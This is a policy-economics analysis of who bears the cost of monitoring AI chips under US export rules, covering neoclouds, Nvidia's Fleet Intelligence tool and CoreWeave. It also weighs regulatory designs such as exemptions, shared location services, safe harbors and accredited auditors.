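Neoclouds, universities and AI startups do not appear to have published what monitoring costs them. Many of the duties are too new for a full year of accounts, and a neocloud may not want its customers or lenders to know how much it spends on compliance. If operators send BIS their costs under the November rule, the most useful submissions would separate fixed costs from those that rise with each chip and customer, since a single total can't show whether a smaller company would pay less.

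## Who pays in the end, and which firms gain or lose business?

Competition limits how far a cloud provider can raise its prices to cover the cost of monitoring. If every provider has the same new cost and can add chips freely, customers end up paying nearly all of it. Providers pay a larger share of it when chips are scarce. A provider whose costs rise more than its rivals' also has to cover most of the difference itself. Small neoclouds outside the United States often have higher monitoring costs than American companies, so they probably stand to lose the most.

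### A three-cent example

Suppose providers rent out 100,000 identical chips at $3 an hour, and customers want 1,000 fewer chips for every 3-cent rise in the hourly price. Now suppose a new rule costs every provider 3 cents per chip-hour, or about $263 a year for a chip in constant use.

If providers can buy as many chips as they like, competition keeps the price close to the full cost of supplying a chip, including a normal return for investors. The rule raises that cost by 3 cents, to $3.03. At $3, providers no longer earn enough to replace their old chips, so supply shrinks until the price reaches $3.03 and customers rent 99,000 chips. Customers then pay the whole 3 cents, though the price could take years to rise that far.

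If nobody can get more chips, the price depends on what customers will pay for the 100,000 that exist. At $3.03, customers would rent only 99,000. The owners of the 1,000 idle chips would rather rent them out for $3 than earn nothing. The price therefore falls back to $3, and the providers pay the whole 3 cents.

Most markets fall somewhere between these extremes. For a small cost that every seller in a competitive market has to pay, the formula is:

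pass-through = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

An elasticity is the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by 1 percent. Demand elasticity here is 1, because a price change of 3 cents, or 1 percent, changes rentals by 1,000 chips, also 1 percent.

| Supply elasticity | Pass-through | Customers pay | Providers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no more chips available) | 0% | 0 cents | 3 cents |
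| 0.25 | 20% | 0.6 cents | 2.4 cents |
| 1 | 50% | 1.5 cents | 1.5 cents |
| 4 | 80% | 2.4 cents | 0.6 cents |
| Unlimited | 100% | 3 cents | 0 cents |

AI chips have been scarce, so providers have probably been near the top of this table. But Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a company filing. If that leads to enough new chips to meet demand, customers will bear more of the cost.

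The chip designer could also bear some of the cost. If the rental price stays at $3 an hour, monitoring that costs 3 cents an hour reduces what a chip earns its owner by about $1,314 over five years, so the most a buyer should be willing to pay for the chip falls by the same amount. But Nvidia has little reason to offer a discount while buyers without this cost will pay full price.

### When only some sellers pay

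The earlier comparison had a startup with 1,000 chips, a neocloud with 20,000 and a hyperscaler with a million. If their monitoring costs recur every year and the hyperscaler can expand whenever the price makes it worthwhile, the price rises only by the hyperscaler's cost of $31.75 per chip a year. The hyperscaler would take customers from anyone who charged more.

| | Cost per chip | Recovered through price | Left to pay |
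|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | $267.00 | $31.75 | $235.25 |
| Neocloud | $64.50 | $31.75 | $32.75 |
| Hyperscaler | $31.75 | $31.75 | $0 |

A chip that rents for $3 an hour brings in $26,280 a year, so the startup loses about 0.9 percent of its revenue. If its profit was 5 percent of revenue, it loses about 18 percent of that profit. A startup with no profit yet would need its investors to cover the cost.

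The result changes if large providers can't expand and customers need the startups' chips as well. The price would then have to rise by the full $267 for startups to keep replacing their chips. The hyperscaler, with a million chips, would also collect the higher price and gain about $235 million a year after paying for its own monitoring. That gain seems unlikely to last in AI computing, because the hyperscalers are the companies best able to expand.

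### Nvidia, the hyperscalers and CoreWeave

Nvidia could absorb a cost far more easily than most of its customers. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ended October 25, 2026, with a gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) of 74.8 percent and operating income of $77.5 billion.

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that location verification would cost under $1 million for firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 landmark servers. That is many more servers than IAPS assumed in 2024. Even so, the first year would cost at most $13.5 million, an amount Nvidia earned about every 23 minutes last quarter.

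A chip designer with Nvidia's market power wouldn't necessarily raise its prices to recover a fixed monitoring cost, because a fixed cost doesn't change the most profitable price. If the designer already charges that price, raising it would reduce its profit. A monitoring cost on each chip does raise the most profitable price. Suppose a designer would sell nothing at $87,500 and sells 20 more chips for every dollar it takes off the price. If each chip costs $12,500 to make, the most profitable price is halfway between the two, or $50,000, which gives a gross margin of 75 percent. Adding $20 of monitoring to the cost of each chip raises that price by $10, so the designer and its customers each pay half.

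Hyperscalers spent $60.1 billion on Nvidia's data center products in the same quarter, according to secwatch.observer. At the $50,000 per chip assumed earlier, that would buy about 1.2 million chips, and monitoring them at $31.75 each would cost $38 million a year, or 0.06 percent of the purchase. Hyperscalers also use many of their chips for their own products, where there is no rental price to raise. They could easily keep their prices unchanged, and smaller rivals would then struggle to raise theirs.

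CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, is in a much weaker position. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026) gives its third-quarter revenue as $3.661 billion and its net interest expense as $846 million. Net interest was therefore about 23% of revenue.

CoreWeave is American, so it avoids the five-country license and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement, but its accounts show how monitoring might affect a foreign company with similar debts. Monitoring that cost 0.25 percent of revenue, roughly the share that the neocloud with 20,000 chips would pay, would add $9 million to CoreWeave's quarterly loss, about as much as it pays in interest in a day. A licensing delay would do more harm. If it held up a tenth of the quarter's revenue, the company would miss out on $366 million while still owing the interest, and its loss would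 grow by about half unless it could cut other costs.

Long contracts make it harder to pass on a cost. CoreWeave has a backlog of about $132.5 billion, ten times its expected 2026 revenue, and has presumably already agreed the price of much of that work. Unless its contracts let it raise prices when the law changes, any new cost reduces its margin until they expire.

### Exit and merger

Investors were worrying about neoclouds (young AI cloud providers) before the November rule. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* describes concern about how many of them the market can support and about their debt. クラウド Watch's *需要は強いのに売られるネオクラウド* (2026), an October article in a Japanese trade publication, cites a forecast that more than 80 percent of neoclouds will find it hard to stay independent. Dina (2026) reports in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new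 unsecured debt for now* that CoreWeave has ruled out new unsecured debt (borrowing without specific assets as collateral) for now, and that one analyst calls the company "a structurally challenged business".

Monitoring could cause some weak companies to fail, but so could a small change in interest rates. The startup's 1,000 chips cost $50 million. If it borrowed the whole amount, its $267,000 monitoring bill would be equivalent to a rise of 0.53 percentage points in its interest rate. The equivalent rise would be 0.13 points for the neocloud with 20,000 chips and 0.06 points for the hyperscaler. A 3-cent drop in the hourly rental price would cost the startup about as much as all its monitoring.

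Fixed costs also give small operators a reason to merge. If ten startups in the same country each spend $250,000 a year on software, procedures and lawyers, they could save up to $2.25 million a year, or $225 per chip, by doing the work once. The saving is less than 1 percent of their revenue, so it would rarely justify a merger by itself, but it could influence companies already considering one. However, a merged company that linked its data centers would reach the 12,000,000 TPP threshold sooner.

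If several neoclouds fail in 2027, some will probably blame compliance, and their accounts should show whether this is plausible. A company that spent 1 percent of its revenue on monitoring and 23 percent on interest had a debt problem, unless its revenue fell because it was waiting for a license.

### The advantage of an American parent

Buyers with an American headquarters or parent don't need the five-country license. Under the earlier assumptions, a Malaysian company borrowing to buy 500 B200s would pay $888 per chip, or 1.8 percent of the purchase price, for the application and the interest during a 60-day wait.

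Local providers could also lose customers because of the delay. A bank in Kuala Lumpur that needs computing power this quarter may rent it from an American company's Malaysian data center because the local provider can't give a delivery date. Once the bank has moved its data and software there, it may not want to move again.

The exemption also makes foreign operators more valuable to American buyers. A Malaysian neocloud that placed four orders of 500 chips a year would save about $1.8 million a year if an American company owned it. If American companies buy Southeast Asian operators for this reason, ownership will become more concentrated without any data center closing.

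This exemption also benefits small American companies, so it favors firms by nationality more than by size. An American startup with one data center in Singapore can order chips more easily than a Singaporean telecom company with twenty. NVIDIA also plans to compete to build "American infrastructure in every approved region", which suggests it expects American companies to win some of this business.

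### When the supplier also does the monitoring

In early November, before the remote-access rule, Nvidia was already using partner status to encourage monitoring. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported that providers in the region had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. By the end of the month, Nvidia had decided to require the tool for all neoclouds outside the United States. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bloomberg described the wider compliance program as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

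A cloud provider that already depends on Nvidia for chips now also depends on it for proof that the chips are being used lawfully. If Nvidia's tool wrongly indicates that some chips have moved, the provider has to convince Nvidia that they haven't, and Nvidia may have other buyers waiting for the next shipment. A government agency that made the same mistake would usually have to follow an appeal process, but Nvidia's November 30 announcement doesn't describe one.

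The tool could also give Nvidia useful commercial information. Martin reports that customers can use it to view all their GPUs around the world and monitor the health of the systems. Depending on what Nvidia can see and how long it keeps the data, it might learn which customers are short of capacity or which data centers have chips due for replacement. Nvidia could more easily hold out for a higher price if it knew a customer urgently needed more chips. There is no public evidence that Nvidia uses the data this way, and its contracts may forbid it.

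The tool might also make it harder for customers to switch to other chips. Suppose a neocloud spent $10,000 installing Fleet Intelligence and would have to spend the same on a similar tool for 200 AMD chips. That would add $50 to the cost of each AMD chip, which probably wouldn't stop anyone from switching. The obstacle would be bigger if BIS or lenders got used to Nvidia's reports and were suspicious of any others.

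Mandatory verification could also hurt smaller chip designers directly. If a designer had to pay CSIS's upper figure of $13.5 million on its own, it would spend $13.50 per chip if it sold a million chips and $675 per chip if it sold 20,000. Sharing the landmark servers would remove most of this gap.

Nvidia has reason to limit its use of this power. Driving small cloud providers out of the market would leave it more dependent on the hyperscalers, several of which compete with it by designing their own AI chips. Nvidia now does a lot of business outside the hyperscalers. Sales to AI clouds and to industrial and enterprise customers reached $47.5 billion last quarter, up 195 percent from a year earlier, which implies that their share of Nvidia's data center sales rose from about 31 percent to 44 percent. This group includes many companies that aren't neoclouds.

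Martin says Fleet Intelligence is open source, so outsiders can inspect the published code, but they couldn't see what Nvidia does with the results or how it decides whom to supply.

### Buyers turning to chips from elsewhere

CSIS is more worried about foreign buyers' trust than about the technical cost of monitoring. It argues that tracking requirements could lead customers to buy from suppliers that seem politically neutral, perhaps in Europe or Israel, even if their products aren't better. It adds that governments and companies in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe may want technology they control.

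CSIS's evidence is mostly from other products. In the 1990s, the US government promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted communications but gave the government access to the keys. CSIS reports that European and Asian companies marketed alternatives on privacy grounds, and that American companies lost business. It also cites Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have reconsidered buying F-35 fighter jets, partly because embedded software might give the United States control over the jets.

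These comparisons probably overstate the risk from location checks alone. The Clipper chip would have let officials read private messages, whereas a ping reveals only that a chip is within some distance of a server. The F-35's critics also worried about its cost. But buyers may doubt that the monitoring will stop at location, especially if they can't inspect the firmware, so the comparisons could still be a fair guide to what they fear.

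In a more relevant case, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoors. CSIS takes this as an early example of the backlash that security features can provoke. The case shows that suspicion can cause trouble for a chip maker even when no law requires tracking. But China also had a policy of promoting its own chips, so the case is weaker evidence of how a lawful buyer in Brazil or Indonesia would react.

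Avoiding US chips could cost a buyer more than monitoring would. If a foreign chip that does the same work costs 30 percent more than a $50,000 US chip, the buyer pays an extra $15,000. Even the startup would pay only $1,335 per chip for five years of monitoring. At that rate, a buyer that cared only about cost would switch if the foreign chip were less than 2.7 percent more expensive. A buyer that feared losing access to US chips might switch at a much higher price, but that fear comes from the export controls and would remain even if monitoring were free.

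The supply of Chinese chips is also limited, so a buyer in Malaysia that wanted to leave Nvidia might have to compete with Chinese companies for them. In 2025, Transformer described Chinese competitors such as Huawei as far behind in quality and scale, although China reportedly planned to triple its AI chip production the following year. The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

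The risk to US suppliers therefore seems larger over several years than over the next few months. An operator rarely replaces working chips because of a new rule, but it can choose a different supplier for its next data center. By then, foreign chips may be better, and the buyer will remember how the United States treated its last order.

### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The best evidence on how compliance burdens can change technology markets comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which authorities began enforcing on May 25, 2018. Websites use outside vendors for advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. Under the GDPR, a website could be held responsible for how its vendors handled personal data, so it had a reason to drop vendors it didn't trust.

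Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the vendors used by more than 27,000 popular websites before and after enforcement of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, began. One week after enforcement began, the websites used 15 percent fewer vendors for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to keep the largest vendors, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent. Most of the increase came from vendors that handled personal data and from the larger relative shares of companies owned by Google and Facebook.

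The study measures market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares. In a market where four companies have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the shares changed to 49, 29, 15 and 7 percent, the index would be 3,516, or about 17 percent higher. That increase would be noticeable, but all four companies would still be in business.

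By the end of 2018, about seven months later, the changes in vendor use and concentration had disappeared in the market as a whole. They persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely. The study mainly compares the same websites before and after enforcement, so other events could have contributed, but few would explain such a sudden drop that week.

*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert et al., 2022) found a similar pattern among more than 110,000 websites. Google lost less business than other vendors and gained market share in advertising and analytics.

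However, *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation on Internet Interconnection* (Ran Zhuo and colleagues, 2021), a study of internet infrastructure, found that the GDPR had no visible effect on the number or type of agreements by which networks exchange traffic, and only small effects on the entry of new networks. The studies are compatible because the GDPR regulates personal data and affected the advertising business much more directly. Together, they suggest that a rule can help large firms in one part of an industry while barely affecting another.

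In the vendor studies, small firms suffered because websites dropped vendors to protect themselves. A server maker or a bank might likewise stop dealing with small neoclouds in Malaysia, and that loss wouldn't show up in the neoclouds' own compliance spending.

Recovery might be slower for AI chips than it was for web vendors. A website can remove or restore a vendor by changing a few lines of code. A neocloud that loses its bank loan, sells its chips and lays off its engineers can't restart in seven months at the same cost. On the other hand, a server maker with a handful of large customers in Malaysia can investigate each one more easily than websites could judge thousands of vendors.

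### Why the effect on competition could be small

Large companies already have big advantages in money, electricity and access to chips. CoreWeave, for example, plans capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026, nearly three times its expected revenue. A startup that can raise $50 million could not match that even if regulators removed its entire monitoring cost of $267,000 a year, and it would probably still get new chips later than larger buyers.

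This argument works better for average costs than for delays, because a customer comparing two similar neoclouds may choose the one that can deliver a month earlier. A small burden could also matter a lot to a company that is already close to failing.

Monitoring might help some small operators by lowering their borrowing costs. Sellers and lenders can rely on a hyperscaler's reputation, but a new company in Malaysia may look the same on paper as a smuggler's front. Suppose a lender thinks that one in 20 small operators is a front, and that it would lose 40 percent of what it lends to each front. Its expected loss is 2 percent, or $1,000 on a $50,000 chip, which it has to recover from honest borrowers. If location checks drove away half the fronts, the expected loss would fall to about $500. A lender facing competition would pass much of that saving on to borrowers, and they would gain far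 more than the $10 per chip that Fleet Intelligence was assumed to cost a provider with 1,000 GPUs.

Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with an Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to use it helped customers get approved for GPUs. CSIS similarly recommends voluntary verification that gives trusted companies easier access to US technology. The benefit depends on what BIS offers in return. If verification shortened a license wait by 30 days, it would save the Malaysian neocloud $411 per chip in interest, but no current rule promises a shorter wait. If every small provider has to use the tool and waits just as long as before, an honest provider bears the cost and gains only whatever extra trust its lenders and suppliers feel.

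### Signs since November 2026

Most of the evidence since the remote-access rule took effect is about interrupted deals. SemiAnalysis's $12.58 billion estimate of delayed or cancelled business combines the effects of monitoring and prohibition. Some individual cases are easier to classify:

| What companies report | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Data centers in Southeast Asia lose Chinese tenants | Prohibition |
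| Vetted customers in Malaysia go through more checks | Monitoring |
| Foreign neoclouds have to install Fleet Intelligence | Monitoring |
| CoreWeave loses money and avoids unsecured debt | Neither |

Megaspeed International is the clearest case of a firm whose business the rule itself prohibits. According to TechSpot, firms like it built data centers across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and rented the capacity to large Chinese technology companies. The government wrote the rule largely to stop this business, so Megaspeed would have lost it even if checking customers cost nothing. AIAIAI.FYI reports SemiAnalysis's view that Chinese labs may shift to training models in China while running finished models overseas. Foreign data centers would then lose their Chinese training contracts, also because of the prohibition rather than the cost of checking customers.

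Rudometkin's customers are a better example of the cost of monitoring. He said honest Malaysian buyers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance", and he worried that the rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". But he supported safeguards against smugglers, and said it was unclear whether the rules would reduce business or just slow it down. This is one reseller's account, and he gave no figures for lost orders.

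The rule didn't cause CoreWeave's losses, because the company's third quarter ended well before November. Nvidia's figures also predate the rule. Nvidia published its forecast of $130 billion in revenue for the current quarter two days before the rule took effect, and the forecast already assumed no data center computing revenue from China. Some December deliveries won't reflect the rule either, because they were already on their way when BIS issued it.

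Rental prices in Southeast Asia may soon be misleading too. In the three-cent example, suppose Chinese customers rent 10,000 of the 100,000 chips and the rule forces them out. If the chips stay in the market, the price has to fall by 30 cents an hour for other customers to rent them all. That drop costs every provider ten times as much as monitoring does, including providers that never had a Chinese customer. If a small neocloud failed in these conditions, the rule would have ruined it, but monitoring would have caused only about a tenth of its losses. Its former customers would be renting chips for less than before.

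## How could the rules spread the burden differently?

Small firms would probably gain most from a shared location service that charges by the chip, combined with a way for its users to skip the wait for a license. Sharing reduces the fixed cost of location checks, and the wait was usually the larger cost in the earlier examples. Exempting small firms would save them more paperwork, but smugglers could use the exemption too.

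| Design | Who pays | What small firms save | What enforcement loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt firms below a size threshold | Firms above it | Nearly everything, until they grow | Sight of small purchases |
| Put the duty on chip designers | Designers, and customers through prices | Building their own system | Independence, since designers check their own customers |
| Shared service run by a certified third party | Operators, by the chip | Most of the fixed cost | A backup, if there is only one provider |
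| Public funding | Taxpayers | Fees, and perhaps waiting time | Continuity, if Congress stops paying |
| Free choice of method in a trial | Each firm | The cost of a method that doesn't suit it | Comparable results during the trial |
| Safe harbor | Firms that take the approved steps | Legal advice and delay | Smugglers who follow the steps |
| Mutual recognition of audits | Whoever pays for the one audit | Repeat audits | Further chances to catch what an auditor missed |

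### Exempting small firms

If a rule exempts buyers of fewer than 500 chips, a smuggler who wants 5,000 can set up 11 companies and keep each one under the limit. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, treats this as one of the two most likely routes for large-scale smuggling. Shell companies in several countries buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers, then re-export them. If the threshold applies to each site, an operator can also stay under it by splitting its chips between two buildings.

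Regulators can respond with an aggregation rule, which counts together purchases by companies with the same owner, or chips at connected sites, as the November rule does for linked data centers. But the seller then has to find out who owns every small buyer before it knows whether the exemption applies. At $1,000 a check, that adds $125 per chip to the sale of one eight-chip server, even though the exemption was meant to spare the buyer any burden.

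A threshold also discourages honest firms from growing. If crossing it costs an operator $100,000 a year, and each chip brings in $26,280 a year in revenue, of which 5 percent is profit, the operator needs about 76 more chips to earn that money back.

Random visits would make an exemption harder to abuse. If each exempt buyer had a 5 percent chance of a visit each year, and a visit to a 500-chip site cost $11,000, the average cost would be $1.10 per chip per year. Inspectors would have a 43 percent chance each year of visiting at least one of the smuggler's 11 companies, so splitting up the purchase would raise the risk of discovery. They would still have to connect that company to the other ten.

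The United States has already tried to exempt small buyers of AI chips. The White House's January 2025 statement announcing the AI Diffusion Rule, reprinted by The FPS Review, promised to streamline licensing for both small and large chip orders. Most foreign buyers could have received the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a license. By May, AI Frontiers reported, the new administration was working to replace the rule. BIS never enforced it, so nobody found out how much small buyers would have saved or how many shell companies would have used the exemption.

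The 2025 exemption ended with the rest of the rule. It would have let a university in Singapore buy a single server, but the seller now seems to need a license.

### Making one entity responsible for each chip

CSET recommends that a single entity be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, verifying its location and reporting when it is somewhere else, even after several resales. This is meant to reduce noncompliance, because if the duty passed from owner to owner, a shell company that bought a chip would have to report itself. It would also spare small resellers and operators from each needing a tracking system.

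CSET's candidates for this role are BIS, the chip designers and trusted third parties.

BIS has no commercial interest in the result, but it is short of staff. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* notes that a single BIS export control officer covers Southeast Asia and Australasia, and that the agency makes only about 1,500 checks a year on all the goods it controls. IAPS doubts that even the $450 million the administration requested for BIS in fiscal year 2027 would fully close the gap. Salehi's *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (2026) describes a Commerce Department audit that found regulators weren't consistently verifying where controlled exports to China ended up. Giving BIS a duty it can't carry out would save firms money mainly by weakening enforcement.

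Chip designers have the engineers and already control the firmware. A few of them could cover most AI chips, and Nvidia has announced that it will require foreign neoclouds to use its own tool. But a designer that reports a missing chip may lose a customer. It may also learn information that helps it bargain. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* that Nvidia now asks neoclouds for their customer lists and how much capacity each customer needs before it allocates chips, and that it can take chips back if a data center falls behind schedule. Nvidia declined to comment on the report. A legal duty to track chips would give designers an official reason to ask for even more information.

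CSET proposes that a BIS-certified third party run the landmark servers and the servers that receive reports, to avoid conflicts of interest. A chip designer could still be responsible for knowing where its chips should be, but if someone else took the measurement, the designer couldn't quietly ignore a bad result.

### Turning a fixed cost into a fee per chip

To see what sharing would save, suppose that 244 operators have 5 million chips between them. A startup spends $100,000 a year running its own location checks, a neocloud $200,000 and a hyperscaler $1 million. A shared service would cost $10 million a year and charge every operator $2 per chip. Each operator would also spend $10,000 a year on staff time to use it. All these figures are illustrative.

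| | Startup | Neocloud | Hyperscaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of operators | 200 | 40 | 4 |
| Chips per operator | 1,000 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Own system, yearly cost | $100,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Own system, per chip | $100 | $10 | $1 |
| Shared service, yearly cost | $12,000 | $50,000 | $2,010,000 |
| Shared service, per chip | $12 | $2.50 | $2.01 |

The total cost falls from $32 million to $12.44 million a year. The startups pay 88 percent less, but the hyperscalers pay twice as much, and their share of the total rises from about 13 percent to 65 percent.

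How the service sets its fees matters almost as much as sharing does. If every operator paid the same fee, that fee would be about $41,000, and a startup would pay $51 per chip instead of $12.

The hyperscalers would have a reason to leave the service. If they did and it still cost $10 million, the fee would rise to $10 per chip. A neocloud would then pay $10.50 per chip including staff time, slightly more than its own system would cost, so the neoclouds might leave too. If they did, the startups would pay $60 per chip, and the industry would spend $24 million in total.

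BIS could make the service compulsory, but a discount for hyperscalers might be enough. If each hyperscaler paid a flat $990,000, using the service would cost it no more than running its own system. The other operators would pay a $6.04 fee per chip, which would bring the startups' cost to $16.04 per chip, still far below $100.

The saving applies only to location checks, not to customer checks or licenses.

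### Central records and a single provider

A central registry would show who owns the world's most advanced chips and where they are, which would interest competitors, thieves and foreign intelligence agencies. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund responds to the privacy objection by noting that companies like Nvidia already collect far more invasive data about their customers' chips. That is a good reply for any one customer, but a registry would combine the records of rival designers and operators, so a single break-in could expose all of them.

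The registry could hold only an operator's code and the country where each chip should be. The operator would keep the exact address until investigators asked for it. This would slow investigations, and a dishonest operator could use the extra time to move chips.

A single provider could also raise its prices or suffer an outage. An outage would make millions of chips appear unverified at once, and small operators would have the fewest staff to answer the questions that followed. Two providers would reduce both risks. If each cost $10 million and served half the chips, the fee would rise from $2 to $4 and a startup would pay $14 per chip. The total would be $22.44 million, still less than if everyone built their own system.

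### Letting firms choose a method during a trial

CSET proposes that regulators start by letting each responsible entity use the method it prefers, which would give industry time to develop and test different methods. BIS could then require whichever worked best or keep the choice open. Feldgoise told Tavenner that BIS should accept any method that meets CSET's four criteria, which for now means only physical inspections and pings.

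Even this choice would help some small operators, since one with an offline data center could pay for inspections while others could avoid them. The Chip Security Act leaves some time for a trial because Commerce's first review would come about a year after the final rule.

Firms would tend to choose the cheapest method, though, which may not reveal the most. Rehman points out that the March 2026 text requires only one mechanism, so a firm that uses inspections need not also answer pings. A small firm could also choose inspections and then have to pay for pings when the trial ends.

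The act also wouldn't give every firm the same options. The House Rules Committee's July 2025 draft accepted periodic certifications only from companies headquartered in the US and their subsidiaries. The June 2026 text lets Commerce accept them from other firms it trusts, but a new Malaysian operator would first have to earn that trust.

### Safe harbors and accredited auditors

A safe harbor specifies which steps are enough to comply, so a firm doesn't have to pay a lawyer to work that out. Location checks could be one of those steps. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that accurate location reports could reduce the compliance burden by letting owners provide evidence that nobody has diverted their chips.

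Grunewald proposes a similar bargain that relies on human auditors. Importers would hire private auditors, and BIS would accredit the auditors and approve their plans. BIS could then exempt the shipments from licensing. About 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months. Grunewald estimates that this would cost no more than about $2.5 million a year, or $2.50 per chip.

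The estimated cost of inspections may be too low, because 70 inspections a month is 840 a year, which leaves about $3,000 for each. At the $10,000 per visit assumed earlier, the visits alone would cost $8.40 per chip. But the Malaysian neocloud's license application and 60-day wait cost $888 per chip, so replacing them with audits would still save it nearly all of that amount.

The estimate also assumes that auditors visit larger sites more often, which means fewer visits for small operators. But a chip picked at random is more likely to be at a large site, so a smuggler with a small site could face much less than a 95 percent chance of detection.

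Auditors may also hesitate to report the importers who pay them. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, studied a global clothing brand's checks on its suppliers and found that in-house auditors did higher-quality audits and recorded more violations than outside auditors. Clothing factories are very different from data centers, but outside auditors in both industries have to think about their next contract. BIS could assign auditors at random instead of letting importers choose them, though importers could then no longer shop around for a lower price.

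A safe harbor also shouldn't be permanent. In the other smuggling route that CNAS considers likely, smugglers set up a real cloud company, buy many chips and re-export only some of them. Such a company could easily pass its first inspection. The exemption would be safer if it ended when the chips stopped passing checks, and if it never covered a firm that knew about a diversion.

### Paying with public money

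Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that BIS would need 6 to 14 full-time staff to run an auditor program. At the $240,000 per employee that CBO assumed for the Chip Security Act, that would cost taxpayers $1.4 million to $3.4 million a year. If taxpayers paid the whole $10 million for the shared service, a startup's cost would fall only from $12 to $10 per chip. Hiring more people to process licenses could help small foreign operators more, since each 30 days of waiting cost the Malaysian neocloud $411 per chip.

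CNAS argues that better enforcement would probably pay for itself. It estimates that several smuggling cases from 2024 could each have brought penalties of more than $200 million, when BIS's annual budget was $191 million. But penalties are unpredictable and may arrive years after BIS has to pay the investigators.

Many of the small firms with the heaviest burden are foreign, and Congress may not want to subsidize a Malaysian company that competes with American ones. Funding a service that everyone uses might be easier to defend, but if that funding replaced a per-chip fee, the hyperscalers would get most of the benefit.

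### Accepting each other's audits

A small operator's server maker, bank and regulator may each want to inspect its data center. At the earlier rates, inspecting a site with 1,000 chips costs $12,000, so three inspections cost $36 per chip. If all three accepted the same audit, it would cost $12 per chip. IAPS notes that no system for accrediting outside auditors exists yet, so BIS would have to create one before anyone could rely on the results.

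Governments could also accept audits from each other's accredited firms, which would help operators with sites in several countries. They would first have to agree on what an auditor must check. Tech Policy Press doubts that countries now cooperate enough to use chip location data.

Fewer audits also mean fewer chances to correct a mistake. If an auditor misses a diversion 10 percent of the time, three fully independent audits would all miss it only 0.1 percent of the time. BIS could recover some of that protection by repeating a sample of the audits. Reinspecting 5 percent of 1,000-chip sites would cost an average of 60 cents per chip, compared with the $24 per chip saved by dropping the two extra audits.
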